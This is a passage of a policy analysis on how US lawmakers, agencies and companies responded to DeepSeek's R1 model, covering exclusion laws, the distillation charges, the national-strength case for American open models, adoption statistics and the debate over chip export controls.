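The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the fullest official case for exclusion in April 2025. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), it described the company as a profound threat to national security and listed four findings:

1. DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company.
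2. It covertly shapes its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
3. It is "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to copy leading American models.
4. Its model appears to run on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that exporters may not now send to China without a licence.

These findings support different remedies. The first concerns the app and the hosted service, while the second also applies to the weights. The third and fourth concern how DeepSeek made the model, so they are reasons to punish the company or tighten chip controls, but they don't show that R1 is dangerous to run. The committee treated all four as parts of one threat, which made its case more alarming but left unclear what the government should do about a copy of R1 on an American server.

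The committee's wording was also more cautious than its conclusions. It used "appears" and "reportedly" in its claims about the chips. The report opened with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the American lead was "closer to three months" than to 18, well below Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months for V3. The committee called unlawful copying "highly likely" in the report, but its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), presented the copying as something the report had revealed.

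The report had no legal force, and most of its recommendations concerned exports. The law firm Mintz (2025) listed stronger controls, better enforcement and rewards for people who report violations. The committee also wanted the Commerce Department to watch Chinese progress towards highly advanced systems. On the same day its leaders, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Nvidia's chief executive about DeepSeek's chips, and Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, reported that the committee was opening an investigation into the company.

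Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi turned to government purchasing in June, when they introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), Republican Rick Scott and Democrat Gary Peters led the effort in the Senate. The bill would have required a federal council to list AI developed by foreign adversaries, meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to update the list at least every 180 days.

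The bill as introduced told agencies to "review and consider" excluding listed AI products. An agency head who wanted an exception for research, testing, counterterrorism or an essential task only had to send written notice to Congress and the White House budget office. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, described a stricter bill that would bar agencies from using such AI unless both bodies approved. The bill applied to AI "provided by" a foreign adversary entity. That phrase clearly covers DeepSeek's own service, but it may not cover a copy of R1 provided by Microsoft. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025.

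Instead, Congress put a narrower and stricter rule into the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws) gave the secretary of defence 30 days to require the removal of all AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from the Pentagon's systems. Contractors may not use such AI in their work on Pentagon contracts. The ban also covers AI from developers that High-Flyer funds or supports, or in which it owns at least a fifth. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing. Another section gives a similar instruction to the director of national intelligence.

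This law covers downloaded weights because it defines the banned AI by who developed it, not where it runs. The enacted text automatically bans only AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer, although WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) both described a prohibition that extends to AI companies based in China generally. For other Chinese developers, the secretary must only "consider issuing" guidance. The Pentagon therefore had to remove R1 but could keep a model from Alibaba or Moonshot unless the secretary decided otherwise. By the end of 2025, several Chinese companies were publishing strong models, so banning one of them did little to reduce dependence on the others.

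Freshfields compared the law with the 2019 ban on telecommunications equipment from companies such as Huawei. Weights are harder to trace than equipment, since an American company can download a model, retrain it, rename it and sell it inside another product. The law also covers "successor" AI, a word Freshfields warned could be difficult to interpret. One hard case is R1 1776, which Perplexity released but DeepSeek mostly trained.

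### The listing that the White House held back

Officials also considered adding DeepSeek itself to the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. These licences are hard to get, so a listing works as a partial blacklist. In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that a committee of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek the year before. The committee had also approved adding the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations.

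The Trump administration had not blacklisted DeepSeek because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, linked the delay to President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. Approval by the agencies normally leads to a listing, so the hawks had won the argument inside the government before diplomatic concerns held up the listing. Nothing in these accounts suggests that objections from open-source advocates played any part.

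A listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology. Americans could still have downloaded DeepSeek's models, because the list restricts exports to a company, not imports from it. DeepSeek could also still have obtained published American weights, since export rules generally don't cover material that anyone can download. The episode is therefore better evidence of how far the White House would go against a Chinese company than of its views on open weights.

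### The charge that DeepSeek copied American models

The third finding in *DeepSeek Unmasked* gave hawks a cause in common with American companies that sell closed models. It concerned distillation, which begins when an engineer sends many prompts to one model, the teacher, and saves its answers. The engineer then trains a second model, the student, to reproduce them. For each token in a saved answer, the training program looks up the probability that the student gave to that token and calculates a penalty:

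penalty = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

The penalty is about 2.3 if the student gave the token a probability of 10%, and about 0.1 if it gave 90%. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to lower the average penalty over all the answers, until the student responds much as the teacher would. A company that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every other token, so the student learns more from each answer. An outsider usually gets only the text, but that is enough to train a student. DeepSeek used only text when it trained its six small models on samples prepared for R1.

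A developer can keep its weights secret and still lose some of their value through distillation. Anyone who can buy answers from a closed model can use them to train another model, unless the developer notices and closes the account. Hawks had assumed that the abilities of American models would stay in America as long as the weights did. Distillation was a reason to doubt that, whether or not DeepSeek had used it.

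In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of the outputs but forbid using them to develop competing models. The company did not publish account records or samples that would have let outsiders test the claim.

In its later revision of the R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding such material in the final stage of V3's basic training. DeepSeek's account is no more independent than OpenAI's claim. However, the R1-Zero experiment limits how much copying could explain, because that model improved greatly at mathematics with no worked solutions to imitate. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from customers,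 so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. Distillation may have given DeepSeek a better starting model or better examples for the finished R1, but it can't account for most of R1-Zero's improvement.

In March 2025 OpenAI responded to the White House's request for advice on its coming AI Action Plan. It described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared it with Huawei. It warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and proposed that the United States and its closest partners ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks such as the theft of intellectual property. The privacy argument applies to DeepSeek's hosted service but is much weaker for weights on an American server, where manipulation is the more relevant concern. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the proposal, since R1 was a free competitor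 to a product it sold.

The committee's report, published a month later, drew on information from OpenAI. When Moolenaar introduced the No Adversarial AI Act that June, he used the charge to explain Chinese progress in general: "The CCP doesn't innovate – it steals, scales, and subverts." DeepSeek's published work on V3 and R1 contradicts the first claim. But the charge let hawks treat R1 as a product of American research and therefore a reason for more controls, while others took R1 as proof that controls had failed. It also gave closed developers a national-security reason to protect their products from imitation.

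Anthropic supplied more detail in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, what other firms had seen. As with OpenAI, readers had to trust the company's own records, but Anthropic made specific claims about numbers and methods. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which is less than 1% of the total and less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for its small models. Even a small number of well-chosen exchanges can be useful, but these figures make a stronger case against the other two companies, and they don't establish how DeepSeek made R1 a year earlier. Anthropic argued that the campaigns were a further reason for chip controls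 because distillation at this scale needs advanced chips.

Many developers replied that distillation is a normal technique, and Anthropic agreed. AI companies regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and DeepSeek invited others to do the same with R1. The dispute is about permission. Using a service under false names and against its terms is a breach of contract and may be more than that, but it isn't obvious that the resulting model is stolen property, especially when the terms give customers ownership of the answers. The committee assumed an answer to that legal question when it used the words "unlawful" and "stealing". Critics also found OpenAI's position awkward because, in the same March submission, it asked the government to protect American companies' freedom to train on copyrighted work without the owners' permission.

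### Who moved towards open American models

There is little evidence that individual hawks changed their minds. The clearest case is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and argued there for an all-out effort to stay ahead of China. The Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023) reported that in October 2023 he predicted a "proliferation problem" as models became cheaper to train. He discussed trying to control the use of open-source AI as one possible remedy, but called the problem unsolved.

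Schmidt was more direct in a 2024 interview with Gardels, in *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*. He did not object to chip controls but said, "I'm much more concerned about the proliferation of open source." He pointed out that published weights went straight to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. On his most recent visit to China, nearly all the work he saw had started from Western open models. He thought China was about two years behind.

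Eight days after R1's release, Schmidt published an article in the Washington Post. Xinhua's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025) reported that he wanted the United States to step up its open-source efforts and its leading laboratories to share their training methods. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in promoting the story, but Schmidt soon made the same case to the Financial Times. Slashdot's *Ex-Google Chief Warns West To Focus On Open-Source AI* relayed his warning that Western countries would have to build open models or risk losing to China.

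He had changed his recommendation, but he still held his earlier fear. In a radio interview that February, summarised in Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), he said that DeepSeek's model created "a problem of proliferation". In March he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which urged governments to keep the weights of the most capable systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Before R1, he had not wanted to abolish open models either. He had told Gardels that they needed safeguards that malicious users could not remove.

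R1 had weakened one of Schmidt's two reasons for caution about open models. If Chinese developers no longer needed Western models to start from, publishing one helped them less. The other reason remained, because a terrorist group could still download a published model. Schmidt could therefore worry about open models as much as before and still prefer that the best ones be American. He was also a major technology investor, which is a reason to doubt that his advice was disinterested.

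Others supported openness after R1 without having clearly opposed it before. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank focused mainly on security, published *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, which advised the Trump administration to take a long view "rather than defaulting to retaliatory measures". It favoured incentives for American AI and described open-source development as a source of national strength. This shows that people concerned with security were arguing for openness, but one commentary is not enough to establish that the institution had reversed its position.

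The members of Congress who were most hawkish and active on DeepSeek mostly kept their earlier positions. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had supported chip controls and the ENFORCE Act before R1, and afterwards they concentrated on keeping Chinese models out of government. They could do this without opposing American open models, which Michael McCaul, their partner on the ENFORCE Act, had promised in 2024 to leave alone. Hawks like these could accept the case for competition without retracting anything, and the administration combined exclusion and competition in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The government could exclude Chinese models from its own systems by passing a law, but competition depended on private companies publishing models they could otherwise sell. As Schmidt complained in February 2025, most of the best American models were closed.

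## How open-source advocates turned openness into an argument about national strength

Hawks who wanted to compete with Chinese open models could not build American ones themselves, and the companies that could mostly preferred to sell access to their models. Open-source advocates, who had mainly defended the freedom to publish before R1, offered both groups a reason to change. After R1, many advocates told Washington that the United States would lose influence to China unless Americans published more.

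### The argument from standards

The new argument has four steps:

1. Developers who want a model they can run and modify build on whichever open model is best for the price.
2. What many developers build on becomes a standard. Engineers learn its quirks, write software for it and share modified versions, which makes it the easier choice for the next developer.
3. A standard brings influence and business to the country it comes from. Its developers decide how the model behaves by default, and its companies can sell the chips, cloud services and support that go with it.
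4. Some country's open models will become the standard, so the United States must have the best ones.

The conclusion holds only if closed models cannot do the same job. Advocates could reply that many users cannot or will not rely on a closed model. Examples include a hospital with confidential records, a scientist who needs to examine the weights, and a government that distrusts foreign suppliers. If American companies offer no open model, these users will take a Chinese one.

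This argument requires only that Chinese open models be good enough to choose, not that R1 was unusually cheap or that open models are safe. In 2024 most of the best downloadable models were American, so until R1 was released, advocates could warn about losing a lead but could not point to a rival that had taken it. The argument also worked better on hawks than the one about marginal risk, which hawks could answer by asking why the country should accept any added risk. Advocates could now reply that withholding a model also carried the risk of losing ground to China, which hawks already cared about.

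### Who made the argument before and after R1

Mark Zuckerberg made most of the argument in July 2024, six months before R1, in an essay published with Llama 3.1 called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected open models to follow the path of Linux, the free operating system that displaced commercial versions of Unix. He also opposed closing American models to keep them from China. He wrote that adversaries were good at espionage and a model fits on a thumb drive, so closing models would mostly deprive start-ups and universities. Only a small part of the essay was about China, though. Much of the rest concerned developers' needs and Meta's interests, including that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, did not make its money by selling access to models.

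Appeals to patriotism grew in November 2024, when Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in a post that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese military researchers had used the model. Fortune (2024) interpreted the post as an attempt to present Meta's AI as "the patriot's choice" and Meta's version of open source as the correct one.

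On 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, Zuckerberg told investors that there would be a global open-source standard and that, for America's national advantage, it should be American. He was now using China as a reason for openness, whereas the previous July he had used it mainly to answer an objection to openness.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people who took R1 to mean that China was overtaking the United States had misread it, and that the correct reading was "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." He added that DeepSeek had benefited from PyTorch and Llama, both of which came from Meta, and that others could now benefit from DeepSeek. This is the older, scientific case for openness, and it fits badly with Zuckerberg's, because if R1 was a victory for openness, it is not obvious why Americans should mind that the winner was Chinese.

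Within the space of a few days, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called R1 both "a profound gift to the world" and "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into a space race. Both remarks suited his interests as an investor in AI start-ups, which could use R1 for free and would gain if fear of China made Congress reluctant to regulate them.

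Hugging Face's position was similarly mixed. The company runs the main site for sharing open models, including Chinese ones, so it benefits from openness in any country, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, still made the national argument. He wrote in VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* that the White House had turned a highly technical topic into "an urgent national concern". Six months later, Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reported wider recognition, especially in the United States, that leadership in open source is critical to global competitiveness.

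Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, turned the argument into a programme, which he first called the American DeepSeek Project and renamed the ATOM Project in August 2025. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* introduced it as a response to America "losing open model relevance" to China and the rest of the world. The project counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one. It called for several American laboratories devoted to open models, each with more than 10,000 leading-edge chips.

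Lambert's main concern was research. In Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, he worried that academics might soon have plenty of computing power but only outdated models to study. This gave him reason to want fully open models, with their data and code, whereas Zuckerberg's argument required only open weights. Lambert also acknowledged that few American companies published strong models because doing so earned them little.

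### What 10,068 comments reveal

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its coming AI Action Plan should contain. The comment period ran until 15 March, so every response came within two months of R1's release. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. They are the largest body of evidence on how people argued about AI policy at the time.

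*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) sorts the comments into six worldviews. Accelerationists want speed and light regulation, while responsible-AI advocates emphasise fairness, documentation and accountability. Open-AI innovators favour open models and shared data. Safety advocates want to prevent catastrophic harm, and public-interest advocates put civil rights and public welfare first. National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

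The researchers had a language model label each comment with a primary and a secondary worldview. They first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models gave the same type of organisation for about 99% of comments and the same worldview for about 85%. The team chose Gemini because it was much cheaper. After discarding 485 comments as vague or unserious, they had 9,583. Of these, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from a broad "civil society" group that included private individuals, universities and trade associations.

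An agreement rate of 85% is respectable for categories that overlap this much, but it does not measure accuracy, since two models can mislabel a comment in the same way. The team also refined its instructions after the comparison, so the figure does not apply to the final labels. People chose whether to write in, though Carvão and colleagues called the responses a representative snapshot of American opinion. Hundreds of comments came from people who opposed the direction of AI altogether, often because developers had trained models on copyrighted work.

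The results for openness are more reliable for the 45 organisations whose submissions the researchers read themselves. Meta called open-source AI "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership" and asked the government to help export open models so that American technical standards would spread. It said that export controls on open weights would only weaken American interests. IBM argued that restrictions would slow the country's effort to "win this technological race". It also made the more traditional argument that outside scrutiny helps people find bias and security flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, wanted the government to let open models move freely around the world "to maintain U.S. leadership in AI".

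Carvão and colleagues found that organisations arguing from national security were split on openness. Meta presented it as a strength, while Anthropic asked for export restrictions on certain model weights and warned that the theft of a single frontier model could undo export controls. The study grouped Amazon with Anthropic, but the Amazon passages it quoted are about cyber defence and secure government systems, so they are weak evidence that Amazon opposed open weights.

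The study is less useful for measuring how far open-source advocates had adopted the hawks' language, because its rules labelled as hawkish any comment that stressed "American AI leadership in the context of international competition." That description fits the argument from standards almost exactly. A company that wanted to publish weights to beat China could therefore receive the same label as one that wanted to withhold them for the same reason. If every open-source advocate had switched from talking about research to talking about China, the number of hawks would have risen even if no one had changed their policy.

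The secondary label reduces this problem, since a comment could count as both open and hawkish. The share of open-AI innovators who also received the hawk label would be a better measure of the shift, and others could calculate it from the researchers' published data. They would still need to compare it with comments from before R1, which the study did not cover.

In March 2024, OpenAI answered NTIA's questions about open weights by saying that it expected the best American AI ecosystem to include both open-weights models and models behind a programming interface. A year later it told the White House that the choice between open and closed was a false one and that the country needed both. Its recommendation was nearly the same, but it gave different reasons. In 2024 OpenAI used foreign adversaries to illustrate the value of keeping models closed. It had cut off state-linked hackers who were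 using its models, which it could not have done if they had held the weights. In 2025 it said that open and closed models together would encourage people to build AI "on American rails".

### The passage in the Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its section on open models begins with their familiar benefits for start-ups, academics and organisations with sensitive data (reproduced in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan then argues that the United States needs "leading open models founded on American values" and that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

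NTIA had made a similar point a year earlier, but it treated the point as one consideration among many and included a procedure for restricting weights if a model proved dangerous. The Action Plan's passage on open models has no such procedure. FedScoop described the passage as a strong endorsement of open-source AI. The passage treats open-source and open-weights models alike, although academics who want to study training data need more than weights.

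The administration left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised only a supportive environment. Its recommended actions were modest:

- help create spot and forward markets for computing power, so that start-ups and universities can rent chips without signing long contracts;
- give researchers more access to private computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme for sharing such resources, and put that programme on a lasting footing;
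- write a new national strategy for AI research;
- have NTIA bring organisations together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

Lambert, who had helped write the comment from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, welcomed the plan. But he noted that shared research computing gives many people a small amount of computing power each, whereas training a strong model takes a large amount in one place. He was also reassured that the administration had told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which suggested to him that the White House was unlikely to ban DeepSeek or Qwen soon.

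### The money that followed

The Action Plan's passage on open models came with no budget. The most direct federal support arrived three weeks later, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute to build fully open models for science, with $75 million from the foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. The foundation presented the award as part of the plan's agenda, though it could hardly have solicited, reviewed and approved a project of this size in three weeks.

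The award was large for academic AI but small beside what Lambert was asking for. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its chips, the computing for just one of the laboratories he proposed would cost:

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours a year × $2 = about $175 million a year

That is more than the whole award, before salaries and data, and Lambert wanted several laboratories with newer chips.

A year later, on 7 August 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weights models for fields such as materials, fusion and biology. The initiative is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025 as a national effort to speed up science with AI. The department is developing the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, an American company whose largest earlier model has 400 billion weights.

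The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) invited universities, companies and laboratories to offer scientific text and code for the model's basic training, or worked examples, tests and simulated tasks for the later stages. Reviewers check each offer for scientific fit, rights, readiness and technical compatibility. Contributors get early access to the models and credit in the technical report. Neither announcement named a sum of money. The first deadline for training data fell a week after the launch, with delivery two weeks later, so the department was evidently looking for existing material.

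Larger sums went to the Genesis Mission as a whole. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium*, reported contributions of tools and computing credits from companies including Nvidia, AMD, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The total does not measure support for open weights, because it covers the whole mission and several of the donors sell closed models.

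In the main new rule, issued the day the Action Plan appeared, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote packages of American chips, software, models and applications to foreign buyers, but he did not require the models to be open. So the argument about national strength won open-source advocates official approval and some science funding. Companies remained free to publish their models, but the argument did little to change what they could earn by doing so.

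### OpenAI's open models and Meta's closed ones

On 31 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, which Lambert called its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It came in two versions, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, under a permissive licence. OpenAI reported that the larger one performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, and could run on a single high-end chip. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5,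 its new leading model, and kept it closed.

That timing suggests how much the argument had influenced the company. OpenAI published models good enough to compete with Chinese ones for developers who wanted weights, while protecting the product that earned its revenue. It also had a commercial reason to do so, since a developer who starts with a free OpenAI model may later pay for a better one.

Meta moved away from openness. On 30 July 2025, a week after the Action Plan endorsed the argument he had been making, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reported that Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence and that Meta might be preparing to publish less. In April 2026 the company announced Muse Spark as a closed model, according to Citizen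 Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*.

Zuckerberg returned to the national argument in August 2026 with a 6,500-word essay. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough for a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). In October it published the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta framed the release in national terms in the title of its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But it was keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

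Commercial reasons seem to explain Meta's openness better than concern for national strength does. Meta released a closed model in April 2026, when Chinese open models had a much larger lead than in January 2025 and the national-strength argument was therefore stronger than when Zuckerberg first made it to investors. Nolan suggested that Meta's return to openness might be an attempt to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it gave Meta a political case for government support. By autumn 2026 Meta and OpenAI, which had started from opposite positions, had much the same policy of publishing good models and selling access to better ones.

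### Whether developers really chose Chinese models

The argument's premise that American open models are behind is easier to test than its advocates' motives. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models using three measures of adoption. Lambert leads the campaign for American open models, so he has an interest in showing that they are behind, but the counts come from Hugging Face and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

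| Measure | What it counts | Chinese share, earlier | Chinese share, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads | Every request for a model's files on Hugging Face since November 2023 | 29% (March 2025) | 56% (March 2026) |
| New derivatives | Modified versions that people upload to Hugging Face in a month | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Tokens | Text that the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter process in a month | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (January 2026) |

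Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, within days of the Action Plan. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

Each measure has a different flaw. Downloads overstate use when automated tests fetch the same files repeatedly, especially for small models, and understate it when a company downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers. Derivatives show that someone adapted a model, but many of them have few users. Token counts come closest to measuring actual use, but they cover only OpenRouter's customers, who may switch models more readily than a bank or a ministry would. The figures also exclude closed models, so they show only who leads among open models.

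The three measures still show the same trend, which is unlikely to be an accident when their errors are so different in kind. Lambert and Brand also compared test results and found that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, with DeepSeek's V3. The gap in quality has stayed smaller than the gap in adoption. A small advantage in quality thus seems to bring a large one in use, which supports the claim that developers flock to whichever open model is best.

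Which model is best depends on what people can run, and about three-quarters of downloads went to models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen family, which comes in many sizes, had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about four-fifths of the Chinese total. DeepSeek led among the very largest models, but it overtook France's Mistral only in January 2026, with 128 million downloads. China's lead in downloads comes mostly from Alibaba, and it began with Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1.

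American models did well when companies published competitive ones. To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand divided a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model in its size class at the same age:

relative adoption = downloads after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model after t days

A score of 1 means a model has kept pace with the tenth-ranked one. The larger gpt-oss model scored about 19 after a week and about 20 after six months, while DeepSeek's V3.2 never reached 1. These scores are encouraging for people who want American companies to publish more, and they suggest that China's lead was due less to developers' loyalty than to a shortage of American alternatives.

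### What a standard is worth

Loyalty matters because the argument assumes that a popular model becomes hard to replace. Older technical standards worked this way, and a company that had written its software for one operating system needed years to move to another. But a developer who rents a model through OpenRouter can often switch models by editing one line of code, since many models accept requests in the same format.

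Meta's models accounted for 37.4% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens in January 2025, their highest share. By August, no Meta model was among the month's ten most popular open models, the only ones the data include. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, went from no recorded share to 27.2% within about a month of releasing a model in December 2025. These shifts suggest that leading for a year gave Meta almost no protection against a better model.

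Developers are slower to abandon a model they have modified. Meta's and Google's models were each still the basis for about 10% of new derivatives in the year to March 2026, though both companies released few models. A team that has tuned a model has tested it, learned its faults and perhaps built other tools around it. But the team can usually reuse its training examples on the next model. Standards in AI seem to last for months, or perhaps a year or two, much less than the history of Linux would suggest.

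A country that wants influence through open models must keep publishing good ones, so a single success like gpt-oss is not enough. But countries that have fallen behind can catch up quickly, which makes the warnings about a permanent Chinese standard less convincing.

The benefits of setting the standard are uncertain too. A model's default answers may influence millions of users, but anyone with the weights can change those answers, as Perplexity did when it retrained R1 to discuss Chinese politics. Revenue from a model does not reliably go to its home country either. Microsoft and Amazon earn money by hosting Chinese models, often on Nvidia's chips. The clearest cost is to American companies that sell AI. Citizen Digital reported that cheap Chinese open models had pushed them to lower their prices and build cheaper models of their own. American businesses that buy AI benefit from those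 lower prices.

The company that pays to train an open model captures only a small part of whatever the nation gains. Lambert thought this was why few American companies published strong models. A real national benefit would be a reason for public funding, as it is for roads and weather services, but the government had offered little. If the benefit is small, companies have been right to keep their best models closed.

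### Open weights help rivals too

Hawks had already objected that a model published for a start-up in Brazil is also available to the People's Liberation Army. Advocates of the new argument had a good answer for models no better than the best Chinese ones, since a rival gains little from a second model of the same quality. But they wanted American open models to be the best in the world. The answer gets weaker as that policy succeeds, because a rival gains more from downloading a model that is further ahead of its own.

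Zuckerberg replied in 2024 that adversaries would steal closed models anyway, and that working closely with the government would let American companies use each advance first. The theft argument is stronger for a laboratory with poor security than for one that invests heavily in protecting its weights. The head start is real but brief, because a rival can download an open model on the day of its release. In practice, companies avoided the problem by publishing models less capable than their best. This limits what a rival can gain, but it also makes it easier for Chinese developers to publish something better.

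### American openness and openness

Many advocates had supported open models because nobody owns them, but those who make the national argument want the world to choose models because of where they come from. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) identified this tension in the Action Plan. It explained that countries worried about their sovereignty like Chinese open models because they can control them without signing a contract with an American provider. The administration presumably wanted those countries to choose American models instead. A government that downloads an American open model does gain independence, including the freedom to replace that model with a Chinese one such as Qwen.

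A model's nationality is also hard to assign. In November 2025 the American company Deep Cogito released what it called the leading American open-weights model, which Hugging Face noted was a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3. LeCun would have called this ordinary scientific exchange. It is an embarrassment for those who want an American standard, and hawks who worry about hidden behaviour in Chinese weights see a security risk in a model presented as American.

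The two arguments for openness conflict most clearly over Chinese models. Valuing openness for its own sake implies that Americans should be free to use them, but a ban might strengthen the United States by sending developers to American alternatives. Zuckerberg rejected that step in his August 2026 essay. Nolan reported that he did not consider limits on foreign open models "an effective solution". He wanted the government to remove obstacles for American developers, including disadvantages in access to training data. But he objected to restrictions because he thought they would not work, so his objection would not apply to one that did.

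## Whether DeepSeek showed that chip export controls fail

Zuckerberg doubted that limits on foreign models would work, and after R1 many people doubted the limits on chips too. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022 to hold Chinese AI back, yet a Chinese company had just come within months of the American leaders. Hawks and safety advocates had agreed on withholding weights and controlling chips. R1 had already weakened the case for withholding weights, so if chip controls were useless too, the two camps had little left to agree on.

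Whether the controls failed depends on what they were for, and people often argued about them with different aims in mind.

| Possible aim | What would count as failure | What R1 revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep China from building any strong model | One strong Chinese model | Failure |
| Slow China down | China advancing as fast as it would have without controls | Little, because nobody can observe a China without controls |
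| Limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run | Chinese companies serving as many users as they like | Little, though DeepSeek soon struggled to serve its own users |
| Preserve an American lead | The lead closing | A lead of months |

Few defenders of the controls had promised that they would keep every strong model out of China. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, described the controls as a constraint that accumulates over time, while critics usually judged them by whether China was still advancing. In 2022 the US government stated a narrower purpose, which was to deny advanced AI to the Chinese military and intelligence services. R1 poses a separate problem for that purpose, because its weights are open and the Chinese military can download them.

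### The case that the controls backfired

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Chinese engineers looked for ways to train good models on fewer chips because they could not always buy more computing power, as American companies could, and the American companies therefore had little reason to use it carefully. Brookings expected China to make its own leading-edge chips eventually, which would give it both the hardware and the better methods. The commentary also named two older weaknesses in the controls, a black market in controlled chips and Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power in other countries. It concluded that the United States should try to advance faster than China and stop trying to hold it back.

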